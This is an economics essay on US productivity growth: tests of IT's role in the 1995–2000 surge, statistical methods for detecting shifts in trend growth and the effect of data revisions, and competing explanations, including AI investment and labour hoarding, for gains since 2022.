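Growth accounting assumes that every computer earns a normal return, even those bought by internet start-ups that soon went bankrupt. Comparing industries can test whether heavy users of IT did better.

Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, summarised a test, published in full the following year, of whether IT caused the surge. For 61 industries, he compared growth in output per full-time-equivalent worker in 1987–95 with growth in 1995–99. He reasoned that if IT was responsible, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that used IT most heavily, whereas a general boom should have raised it regardless of IT use. He measured IT use by IT's share of each industry's capital services in the early 1990s, before the surge began.

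Productivity growth sped up in 38 of the 61 industries. The average gain was 1.09 points a year and the median 0.60, so some industries gained far more than the typical one. Productivity grew about one point a year faster in IT-intensive industries than in the others, and growth essentially did not speed up in industries that used little IT. Among broad sectors, retailing gained 2.06 points, almost as much as durable goods manufacturing, the sector that made the computers.

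This was good evidence against a purely cyclical explanation. Earlier accelerations had mostly followed slowdowns, when firms had idle staff and machines to put back to work, but this one began well into a long expansion. The business cycle could explain Stiroh's result only if it had also favoured the industries that had bought the most IT. That may have been true of stockbrokers during a stock market boom, and Stiroh noted that the exceptional gains in some financial industries might reflect how statisticians measure their output. But his tests did not depend on a few such outliers.

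Stiroh acknowledged that causality was "only imperfectly controlled for". Firms might have bought computers because they expected to grow. He answered that such firms should have bought more of everything, while only IT investment consistently came before gains. That makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a manager who expects a busier office may well order computers first.

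The comparison also could not show how much IT added to national growth, because comparing groups removes whatever they share, whether or not IT caused it. Suppose growth rises by 1.5 percentage points among heavy IT users and by 0.5 among light users. The difference is one point, but the 0.5 points that both groups gained could come from the boom or from computers that helped everybody, perhaps by lowering suppliers' prices. So Stiroh's result supported the claim that IT mattered but did not confirm the two-thirds estimate.

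### Growth without the investment boom

The hardest test of the IT explanation came after 2000. Gordon reports that IT spending fell from 4.55 percent of GDP in 2000 to 3.83 percent in 2002. Yet growth in output per hour rose from 2.45 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 3.51 percent between mid-2000 and the end of 2003. If buying IT had caused the first surge, the drop in spending should have slowed growth.

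Gordon compared Oliner and Sichel's original figures with an update that used the same method. The table shows changes from the 1973–95 average, in percentage points a year, with all chips counted as IT.

| | 1995–99, data of 2000 | 1995–99, data of 2003 | 1995–2002, data of 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup in output per hour | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| IT's contribution, making and using | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
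| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| IT's share of the pickup | 81% | 98% | 76% |

IT's contribution hardly changed, but its share varied a lot because revisions and extra years of data altered the total. Another revision in the summer of 2003 would have cut the last figure from 76 to 67 percent.

The table also overstates IT's role in two ways. First, when a firm with 100 computers lays off ten of its 100 workers, it has more computers per worker without buying any. Employers cut hours sharply in 2001 and 2002, and this effect hid a halving of IT's own contribution between 2000 and 2002. Second, firms may have bought computers in place of other equipment. On the revised data for 1995–99, IT capital added 0.53 points more to growth than in 1973–95, but other capital added 0.26 points less. If computers replaced all the missing equipment, the net gain from capital was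 only about 0.26 points, and IT's share of the pickup falls from 98 to roughly 70 percent. Because this assumes full replacement, 70 percent is a low estimate.

One explanation for why growth continued was the productivity J-curve. In the late 1990s firms paid programmers, consultants and trainers to reorganise work around new systems. This investment went uncounted, which held measured growth down. After 2000 firms laid off many of these people but kept the improved processes, which pushed measured growth up. When Oliner and colleagues added intangible capital to the accounts, growth was higher in 1995–2000 and lower after 2000 than in the published figures.

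Gordon's other explanation was cost-cutting. Profits had collapsed, and managers whose pay depended on share prices were under pressure to cut staff. Oliner and colleagues found evidence for this too. Industries whose profits had fallen most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest gains in output per hour afterwards. When they repeated the comparison of industries, they found that IT capital was linked to productivity gains in the 1990s but not after 2000.

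The lack of a link counts against Stiroh's expectation in 2001 that heavy IT investment would keep raising productivity after a lag. It also makes his earlier result more believable, because if heavy users of IT had simply been industries that always improve faster, they should have stayed ahead.

Then growth slowed. In early 2007 Oliner and colleagues estimated trend growth in output per hour at 2.25 percent a year, with a range from 1.25 to 3.25. Growth averaged 1.5 percent from late 2007 to late 2019, inside the range but well below its centre. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study *Productivity in the Slow Lane?*, Wang and Pearson found that both the speed-up in TFP and the later slowdown were widespread across industries.

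A technology can raise growth for a while and then stop, so the slowdown does not show that economists were wrong to credit IT with the surge of 1995–2000. Some of them had seen reasons why the boost might end. In *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, Jorgenson traced the faster fall in computer prices to chipmakers, who around 1995 began to release new generations of chips every two years instead of every three, and he warned that the acceleration might be temporary. Gordon pointed out in 2004 that firms could build their first websites only once, and that they had replaced computers early for fear of date errors in the year 2000. He suggested that the rapid growth of 2000–03 might prove to be a peak.

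### The same computers in Europe

European firms could buy the same computers and software as American firms, and Jorgenson found that IT investment surged after 1995 in every industrialised country. Yet Gordon reports that growth in economy-wide output per hour fell in the European Union from 2.5 percent a year in 1990–95 to 1.3 percent in 1995–2003, while in the United States it rose from 1.0 to 1.9 percent. He took this as a sign that Oliner and Sichel had credited IT with too much of the American surge.

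Europe is an imperfect control group. Hours worked there went from shrinking by 1 percent a year to growing by 0.8 percent, and an influx of workers can hold down output per hour. Performance also varied within Europe. Ireland, Finland, Sweden and Denmark had faster TFP growth than the United States in the 1990s, while Portugal, Spain, Italy and Greece had bought far fewer computers. Countries that used more IT tended to have faster TFP growth.

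Gordon cites a study by Bart van Ark and colleagues in which three industries accounted for the whole American lead in productivity growth in the late 1990s. Retailing accounted for 55 percent of it, wholesaling for 24 and securities trading for 20. All three used IT heavily. But another study Gordon cites found that all of the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones. The average existing shop became no more productive, although old and new shops alike had installed scanners and computers.

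Gordon thought the buildings explained the difference. The new shops were mostly large discount stores, with tall racks, forklift trucks and big car parks. In much of Europe, planning rules, restricted opening hours and labour laws made such stores hard to open. If he is right, computers achieved little without new stores in either the US or Europe. But new stores might not have done as well without computers, since a chain with thousands of products needs some way to track them.

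Dividing the credit may then be impossible in principle. Suppose a retailer cuts its costs by 10 percent only when it has both large stores and computerised stock control. Removing either would eliminate the whole saving, so each caused all 10 percent. Growth accounting still assigns them separate contributions, because it values each input at what it earns. A similar problem arose with electricity in the 1920s, when factories gained from electric motors and a more stable workforce at the same time.

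### How long each answer took

The surge began at the end of 1995, and economists settled the questions about it at very different speeds.

| Claim | First made | Years from onset to a settled answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient production of IT raised growth | 1999 | 4 | Held |
| Much of the pickup in 1995–99 was cyclical | 1999 | 8 | Mostly rejected |
| Use of IT was a main cause of the pickup in 1995–2000 | 2000 | 11 | Held |
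| IT explained about two-thirds of it | 2000 | Never settled | Estimates from 67 to 98 percent |
| The faster growth would last | 1999 | About 10 | Rejected |

The quickest answer covered only the contribution of computer makers. By early 2000 Oliner and Sichel put it at about 0.3 points, and so did Gordon, who disagreed with them about almost everything else. It was easier to measure because the industry was small, its prices were falling fast and official price indexes already captured the fall. The effect of using IT took longer to measure because it was spread across the economy and mixed up with reorganisation, cost-cutting and new kinds of shop.

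Oliner and Sichel were already right in 2000 that IT was the largest single cause, but their numbers were less secure. Within about three years, data revisions alone cut the estimated pickup in TFP growth outside the IT industry from 0.35 to 0.15 points, using the same method for the same years. Gains from using a new technology appear in this part of the accounts if firms get more out of it than they paid for.

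## How soon can statistics show that productivity growth has shifted?

American productivity growth picked up at the end of 1995. Four years later, Robert Gordon could still argue from the data he had that much of the pickup was a temporary boom. Growth in output per hour varies so much from quarter to quarter that a lasting rise in its trend is hard to detect. How long economists have to wait to detect one depends mainly on the size of the rise and of the quarterly swings.

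### The noise in quarterly growth

Statisticians report quarterly productivity growth at an annual rate, which multiplies any one-time fluctuation or measurement error by about four. If output per hour rises by 1 percent in three months, the reported figure is about 4 percent. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 article by Kahn and Rich for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American productivity growth had been above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters since 1947. Productivity also typically falls in recessions and jumps when recovery begins.

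The usual measure of such swings is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one quarter's growth and the average. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, put it at 4.19 percentage points for 1948 to 1973, 2.99 for 1974 to 1995 and 2.53 for 1996 to 2002. The pandemic brought back extreme swings, so 3 points, about twice the average growth rate of the 2010s, is a reasonable round figure for today.

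### Deriving the waiting time

Suppose trend growth was 1.5 percent a year and then rose by d percentage points, and an economist averages growth over the n quarters since. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so if one quarter's growth has standard deviation s, the average has a standard deviation of s/√n, called its standard error.

The economist wants to raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time. With noise that follows a bell curve, that means announcing a shift only when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the old trend. The economist also wants an 80 percent chance of spotting a real shift. For that, the true new trend has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. So the rise must equal 2.487 standard errors:

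d = 2.487 × s/√n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 6.2 × (s/d)²

If the standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth, s, is 3 percentage points, a one-point rise in growth takes about 56 quarters, or 14 years, to detect. A three-point rise takes about six quarters. The wait depends on the square of the ratio of s to the rise, so halving the rise makes the wait four times as long.

| Rise in trend growth | Quarters needed if s = 2.5 | if s = 3 | if s = 4 |
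|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 155 | 223 | 396 |
| 1 point | 39 | 56 | 99 |
| 2 points | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| 3 points | 4 | 6 | 11 |

Annual figures don't help. Annual growth is about half as noisy as annualized quarterly growth, but there are only a quarter as many observations, and the two effects cancel.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the economist knows the old trend and when the shift began, and that each quarter's noise is independent of the last, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

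The old trend is also an average of noisy quarters. The business cycle from late 2007 to late 2019 had 48 of them, so with s at 3 points the 1.5 percent average for those years has a standard error of 0.43 points. Waiting for new data doesn't reduce that error. With only those 48 quarters as a baseline, the chance of detecting a one-point rise would never exceed about 75 percent. A three-point rise would still have an 80 percent chance of detection after only about seven quarters.

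Detecting a shift also takes longer when its start date is unknown. An economist who tests every possible date and keeps the most striking result will find apparent shifts in pure noise, so the test needs a stricter threshold. With a threshold of three standard errors instead of 1.645, a one-point rise would take about 133 quarters to detect and a three-point rise about 15.

Dependence between quarters can raise or lower the number of quarters needed. In a boom, good quarters tend to follow good quarters, so each adds less new information. A correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring quarters would raise the number from 56 to about 83. Measurement errors often have the opposite effect. If statisticians overstate output in March, growth looks too high in the first quarter and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel in the average.

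The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts growth in output per hour at 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 (27 quarters), compared with 1.5 percent in the previous cycle. Allowing for noise in both averages, the 0.8-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the trend had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 13 percent of the time. The pandemic quarters were noisier than this calculation assumes, so the evidence for a shift is even weaker.

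### Models with two speeds of growth

Economists can detect a shift sooner by using more history. American productivity growth seems to alternate between long fast periods and long slow ones. Economists who accept that pattern can pool all the earlier slow decades into one baseline and estimate which kind of period the economy is in now. They do this with a regime-switching model, which the econometrician James Hamilton introduced in the late 1980s.

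The model assumes that each quarter's growth is the average for the current regime, high or low, plus a temporary deviation. Economists cannot observe the regime directly. They use past data to estimate the two averages, the size of the deviations and the chance of switching. For TFP, *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) reported averages of 2.0 and 0.6 percent a year and regimes lasting about 60 quarters, which implies roughly a 1 in 60 chance of a switch in any quarter.

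The model then updates its probability every time a new figure arrives. A simplified version for output per hour might use regimes of 3.0 and 1.3 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose the probability of high growth was 19 percent last quarter. Allowing for a possible switch raises it to 20 percent, or odds of 0.25 to 1. The new growth figure, x, multiplies these odds by

exp{[(x − 1.3)² − (x − 3.0)²] / (2 × 3²)}

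which is how much likelier x is in the high regime than in the low one. If growth is 4.9 percent, the multiplier is 1.68, the odds become 0.42 to 1, and the probability rises to 30 percent. One spectacular quarter leaves the low regime more than twice as likely as the high one. If growth then ran at exactly 3.0 percent every quarter, and no more switches were possible, it would take about 22 quarters to get from 20 to 90 percent.

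Economists can also use later data to reassess earlier quarters. The resulting "retrospective" probability is more accurate but unavailable at the time. Even in hindsight, it can be hard to date a shift to within a few years. Foerster and colleagues estimated a retrospective probability of low TFP growth that began to climb in the late 1960s and reached 90 percent only around 1980.

### The San Francisco Fed's two probabilities

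In May 2026 the San Francisco Fed ran an updated version of this model on data up to the end of 2025. The probability that the United States was in a high-growth regime was about 57 percent using output per hour, and about 21 percent using TFP adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines. The TFP result is close to the 25 percent that the earlier version of the model gave for the end of 2019. Revisions and updates make the two TFP figures only roughly comparable, but comparing them gives no sign that six more years of data, including three of rapid AI adoption, have strengthened the case for a shift in TFP.

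The economists then reran the model with data only through the end of 1997 to see what it would have shown in the middle of the last surge. Both probabilities had risen in 1996 and 1997, the one based on output per hour by more, but neither was close to 100 percent. The economists saw a resemblance to the present, which gave them "cautious optimism."

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economists chose an episode they knew had ended in a boom. Mixed signals also come before disappointments, so judging a 57 percent reading requires knowing how often similar readings were followed by no boom. The rerun also used today's revised figures for the 1990s, which, as the San Francisco Fed acknowledges, understates how uncertain things were at the time.

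### Using wages and consumption as extra evidence

Kahn and Rich dealt with the noise by adding other data. In standard growth theory, output per hour, real pay per hour and consumption per hour worked share one long-run trend. Much of the noise differs between the series, so a shift that appears in all three is more believable than a shift in one. They estimated the common trend with a regime-switching model and added hours worked to help remove the business cycle.

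In their 2003 study, Kahn and Rich also ran the model on productivity and hours alone, with data up to mid-2002. At the end of that period, more than six years into the surge, the estimated probability of high growth was near 50 percent. With pay and consumption included, it was about 97 percent. In later work they tried adding share prices, but these were so volatile that they made the estimates worse.

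For their 2006 article, Kahn and Rich repeated the exercise with real-time data, the figures as they stood each August. With the August 1997 data, the model's long-run forecast had hardly moved. A year later the probability of high growth had risen distinctly, and by August 1999 it almost matched the retrospective estimate. They concluded that their model would have detected the change within two years, counting from 1997, the model's date for the shift. Counting from the end of 1995, when output per hour began to speed up, detection took more than three and a half years. That is close to the roughly 15 quarters the formula gives for a rise in trend growth from 1.3 to 2.9 percent, with s at 2.53.

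The model with all the series was more sensitive but gave more false alarms. In 1977, 1986 and 1992, it put the probability of high growth at 72, 82 and 67 percent at the time. With hindsight, the probabilities were 10, 8 and 5 percent. Kahn and Rich noted that false alarms tended to come during recoveries, when productivity growth did rise but it was too soon to tell whether the rise would last. The version without pay and consumption gave fewer false alarms but also missed the real shift.

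Data revisions may have briefly hidden a real slowdown in productivity growth from Kahn and Rich. In mid-2005, weak growth in pay raised their model's probability of a return to slow growth. Statisticians later revised pay upwards, and the warning vanished. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich called it a false alarm and put the chance of slow growth below 5 percent. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which updates the same model, now dates a slowdown from about 2005. It reports that August data showed the probability of high growth falling in 2006, and that the change was clear by 2007.

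AI could weaken this method, which works only if pay keeps up with productivity over the long run. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent but real hourly pay by only 0.7 percent. The share of output going to workers fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If AI is shifting income from workers to the owners of capital, weak pay growth will lower the model's estimate of the probability that productivity growth has shifted up, even if it has.

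### Letting the trend drift

A regime-switching model allows only two trend growth rates, but other models let the trend change a little every quarter. In *Estimates of the Productivity Trend Using Time-Varying Parameter Techniques*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, Roberts (2000) modeled output per hour as the sum of a trend and a cycle, with random shocks to both the trend's level and its growth rate. A filter then divides each quarter's forecast error among these two components and the cycle. This separates a one-off gain, which raises the level but not the growth rate, from a lasting rise in growth.

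It is hard to decide how much of each surprise to attribute to trend growth. If the filter moves its estimate of the trend one-twentieth of the way towards each new figure, it takes about 14 quarters to register half of a lasting shift and 45 to register 90 percent. A faster filter would respond more to temporary changes. Standard statistical methods don't work well for choosing the speed, because shocks to trend growth are so small relative to the other noise that the methods tend to estimate the size of these shocks as zero. Roberts used a correction that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson had published in 1998.

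With data up to mid-2000, Roberts estimated that trend growth had risen from around 1.5 percent to a little over 2.5 percent. When he allowed separately for the build-up of capital, the estimate was a bit more than 3 percent. He also found that productivity returns to trend much faster than total output does, so the boom could explain only a small part of the late-1990s gains. These estimates described the surge well, but they came more than four years after it began, and he did not test what the filter would have shown in 1997. The model also treats every change in trend growth as permanent, so it did not predict that the faster growth would end within a few years.

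### Revised figures

All these methods assume that the growth figures are correct, but the first estimates are partly guesses. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the BLS's first figure for that quarter on 5 November. Thirty-three days later, the BLS revised it to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. It also revised manufacturing output per hour from a 0.3 percent rise to a 0.5 percent fall. In the simplified regime-switching example, the 4.9 percent figure raised the probability of high growth from 20 to 30 percent, whereas 3.6 percent would have raised it to 25 percent.

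Such a change is not unusual. The BLS publishes a first estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter, a second about 30 days later and a third about 60 days after that. From 2001 to 2020, about 80 percent of third estimates were between 1.0 point lower and 1.4 points higher than the first. The revision for the third quarter of 2026 is already near the top of that range, and another is due in February 2027. Revisions to growth over four quarters are about a third as large.

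The figures keep changing after that. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, followed each quarter from 2000 to 2015 for five years after its first estimate and found that estimated growth had moved by an average of 1.64 percentage points. Most of the change came from revisions to output. Early output figures rely partly on projections, which statisticians replace as surveys and tax records arrive. Later revisions also reflect changes in definitions and methods.

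Data revisions affect estimates of productivity more than estimates of output or employment. Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, point out that output and inputs usually rise together, so productivity varies less than output and an error of a given size is larger relative to that variation. Revisions to output and inputs also don't match closely enough to cancel out.

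Averaging over a long period reduces errors that vary from quarter to quarter, but not errors that run in the same direction. Glaser and colleagues found that the first estimates for 2000–2015 overstated growth by an average of 0.32 percentage points. More recently the error has gone the other way. In September 2024 a revision of the national accounts raised growth in output per hour since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year. In August the Cleveland Fed model still placed the economy in the slow-growth regime. By November, with the revised data and one more quarter, the probability of high growth was 41 percent. The revision raised pay and consumption even more than productivity, and the economists thought those increases may have done more to raise the probability.

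In the mid-1990s, revisions mattered because the first figures hid the surge. *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005) describes a conflict at the Federal Reserve between national data, which at first suggested little gain in productivity, and reports from individual firms, which hinted at an acceleration. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2012) found that these reports did much to shape the first impressions of members of the Fed committee that sets interest rates. Alan Greenspan in particular came to mistrust the official data. He was right, but firms' reports would be a poor general test because managers are also enthusiastic about technologies that disappoint.

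Better statistics would remove only part of the delay. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, measured how uncertainty about a year's trend growth falls as data arrive, starting from a forecast made the year before. After every release and revision for that year, 67 percent of the initial uncertainty (measured as variance) about trend growth in output per hour remained. Twelve more years of data cut it to 26 percent. For TFP, the figures were 78 and 36 percent. Most of what economists eventually learn about a year's trend therefore comes from data on later years.

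Estimates of underlying productivity growth can still change a decade later. Goto and colleagues report that the Congressional Budget Office first put underlying TFP growth in 2010, with the effects of boom and slump removed, at 1.2 percent. It later lowered this to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0 percent. The official figure for actual growth in 2010 had stayed near 3.0 percent throughout, so Goto and colleagues attribute the revisions to new judgements about how much of the growth was cyclical.

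### Large shifts and moderate ones

If AI raised productivity growth by three points or more, economists would know within a few years that growth had shifted. The simple test would take about six quarters, and the strict version, which treats the start date as unknown, would take under four years. In the regime-switching example, growth of 6 percent a year would raise the estimated probability that the economy is in the high-growth regime from 20 to 90 percent in about five quarters. But the model would understate the change, because the fastest growth it allows for is 3 percent.

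A moderate effect is much harder to see, especially at the current pace of growth. The Cleveland Fed's two regimes have growth rates of 1.3 and 3.0 percent, and a quarter of growth at exactly their midpoint, 2.15 percent, gives no information about which regime is in place. American output per hour has grown at 2.3 percent a year since 2019. In the simplified example, with no further switches allowed, steady growth at that rate would take more than 120 quarters to raise the probability of the high-growth regime from 20 to 90 percent. When growth is between the two regimes' rates, a two-regime model should produce probabilities that hover between 40 and 60 percent.

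With s at 3 points, a half-point rise would take more than 50 years to detect, even if the old trend and the start date were known. Half a point is still a large gain, enough to raise output per hour by about 5 percent over a decade. If AI is adding that much, tests of the trend will probably miss it for many years, and economists would be wrong to take that as evidence that AI has had no effect.

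## What explains the rise in US productivity since 2022?

Output per hour has grown faster since 2022 than it did before, though economists may need more than a decade to confirm a lasting shift in trend growth. They disagree about both the cause and the size of the increase. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), finds growth of about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 percent in the 2010s, a gap of 0.7 points. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* compares 2.5 percent a year since the start of 2023 with 1.5 percent for 2005 to 2022, a gap of one point. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, compares 2.7 percent in 2025 with a ten-year average of 1.4 percent, a gap of 1.3 points, almost twice Syverson's.

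### Output without new jobs

Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for AI in a *Financial Times* article in February 2026 (summarised in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Government statisticians had just cut their estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Output had kept growing, and forecasters expected GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. If output grows while employment barely does, output per worker must be rising quickly. Brynjolfsson concluded that firms were leaving the early part of the productivity J-curve and entering a "harvest phase". He also described a small group of users whose AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, do weeks of work in hours.

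His growth figure has held up fairly well. Fleming reports in *Q1 2026* that output per hour grew by 2.5 percent over the four quarters to the end of 2025 and by 2.9 percent over the four to March 2026. By the third quarter the rate was 2.4 percent. Hiring has stayed slow too. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports that nonfarm business output grew by 2.6 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter, while hours grew by only 0.2 percent. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that job gains averaged 63,000 a month in the third quarter.

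But the revised job counts explain little of the pickup. The revision removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of a percent of the roughly 159 million on American payrolls. That raises estimated productivity growth by about 0.25 points, a fifth of Brynjolfsson's gap.

Attributing the slow hiring to AI is harder. The same figures would appear if firms had been overstaffed and stopped replacing people who left, or if the remaining staff worked harder. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, responded at the time that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and found no sign of it in the profit margins of companies outside the largest technology firms. Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

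The technology industry offers more direct evidence. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He thought earlier job cuts had probably corrected pandemic overhiring, but the cuts had continued while the industry boomed. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared.

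But this sector sells AI as well as using it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. When such a firm sells a million more subscriptions with the same staff, its output per hour rises, even if the subscribers get no more work done.

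### What a data centre adds to GDP

Growth may also have come from companies' spending on building AI, which counts towards GDP even if the servers they buy prove useless. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that pays for parts and assembly abroad, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $80 million, and GDP rises by $20 million. The calculation subtracts imports only to remove goods that Americans bought but did not make.

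AI's contribution to growth looks very large when technology imports are not subtracted, as in Jason Furman's figure of 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), repeats the calculation with those imports subtracted. The table gives its results for 2025, with growth at annual rates and contributions in percentage points.

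| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in computers | 104% | 62% | 46% |
| Growth of computer imports | 236% | 47% | 24% |
| GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Contribution of technology investment, net of imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

In the first quarter, the subtraction cut the contribution of technology investment from more than one percentage point to 0.3. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the remaining contribution made up around 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15 percent. They add that the national accounts may miss some American income from AI hardware, such as the profits of a chip designer whose factories are in Taiwan.

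At the Federal Reserve, Soto and colleagues use a formula that anyone can apply to public data. For each type of spending, such as software, data-centre buildings, power facilities or computers, it is approximately

contribution to GDP growth = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × growth in this quarter

where multiplying by four turns quarterly growth into an annual rate. They apply the same formula to trade in computers. Trade figures do not separate the computers that firms import from those that households import, so Soto and colleagues count only a fraction of the trade, equal to the share of capital goods in all trade in capital and consumer goods.

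The fraction of computer imports subtracted has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose computer investment starts a quarter at 1 percent of GDP, computer imports start at 0.8 percent, and both grow by 10 percent that quarter. Investment then contributes 0.4 points to annualised growth. Subtracting all the imports leaves 0.08 points, while subtracting 60 percent of them leaves 0.21. Households don't buy server racks, so the Fed formula probably subtracts too little and overstates AI's contribution. The formula also counts power lines that have nothing to do with AI and leaves out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centres.

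Neither calculation allows for the boom's effect on the rest of the economy. Furman (2026) estimated this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He entered the amount by which spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This excess grew from mid-2024 to reach 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. In the model, the extra demand raises interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing. He found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total. Including the boom in share prices, which makes households spend more, raised the estimate to 0.6 percent.

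The result depends heavily on the import share. Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending goes abroad. Carollo and colleagues put the figure for data centres at about half, which would leave about twice as much of the money in the United States, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on their paper. Furman replies that the trade data suggest an import share even higher than his.

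### From GDP to output per hour

A building boom raises hours worked as well as output, because construction takes labor. Even if Furman's 0.3 percent had come with no extra hours, it would have added less than 0.2 points a year to growth in output per hour over the two and a quarter years of the boom. That figure allows for nonfarm business being only about three-quarters of GDP.

Servers also add to the capital that Americans work with, even when they are imported. If the extra spending rose steadily to 1.3 percent of GDP, it has bought equipment and buildings worth about 1.5 percent of a year's GDP. At an annual rent of 35 cents per dollar of capital, which is plausible for machines that firms replace every few years, this would supply services worth 0.5 percent of GDP, adding about 0.2 points a year to productivity growth. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the servers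 are not yet running and companies have cut other investment. Furman reports that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Together, the two effects add at most 0.4 points a year, even with some output counted twice, and nothing before mid-2024.

Data centres also raise output per hour because they sell computing services with few staff. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. If an AI company rents the rack to develop a new model, the accounts can record the rent as investment in research. Measured output per hour would then rise even if nobody ever used the model. If a carmaker rents the rack, the rent is a business cost and adds nothing to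 GDP directly. No data show how sales divide between these two kinds of use, so Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final users.

In the latest BLS release, output per hour at nonfinancial corporations grew by 5.0 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, twice the rate for nonfarm business as a whole, while their profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. BLS calculates corporate output from costs and incomes, including profits, so very profitable chip designers and cloud companies can raise it without adding many hours. This may help to explain the growth in output per hour, but faster work across thousands of ordinary firms would raise it too.

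### Workers that firms had kept on

Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, thinks the pickup has little to do with technology. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021, a practice economists call labour hoarding, because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and that they have since let the surplus shrink. If a firm employs 100 people to do the work of 96 and then lets four go, its output per hour rises by about 4 percent with no new technology.

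Luck finds in national figures that output has grown at about the same pace since 2022 as in 2013–2019, while labour input through 2025 grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. Growth in capital also slowed, which is hard to reconcile with firms replacing workers with machines. Economists at the San Francisco Fed, by contrast, attribute some of the productivity gain to investment. Both can be right, because capital per hour grows faster when growth in hours slows more than growth in capital. If growth in capital falls from 2.5 to 2.3 percent a year while growth in hours falls from 1.7 to 0.4 percent, growth in capital per hour rises from 0.8 to 1.9 percent. With capital earning 40 percent of income, this adds about 0.4 points to growth in output per hour, even though firms are adding capital more slowly.

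Luck then compares the present with earlier surges. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, compared with a norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose too. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, output grew modestly and productivity rose because firms cut hours. He finds that the present looks like 2009 and does not resemble the years before the 1990s surge, when firms were buying personal computers but hours were still rising.

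The latest data support this comparison only in part. Luck writes that hours are now falling, but BLS data show that they rose by 0.2 percent over the past year and by 0.4 percent a year since 2019. That growth is slow, however, and output has not sped up as it did in the late 1990s. The recovery after 2001 is also an imperfect precedent for his argument, because economists who studied it later attributed it partly to cost-cutting and partly to the reorganisation that firms had paid for during the computer boom.

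The national figures can't distinguish the end of labor hoarding from the effect of AI. Firms could be producing as much as before with fewer hours because the workers they no longer employ had been adding little, or because software took over those workers' tasks. Growth accounting records a rise in TFP in either case.

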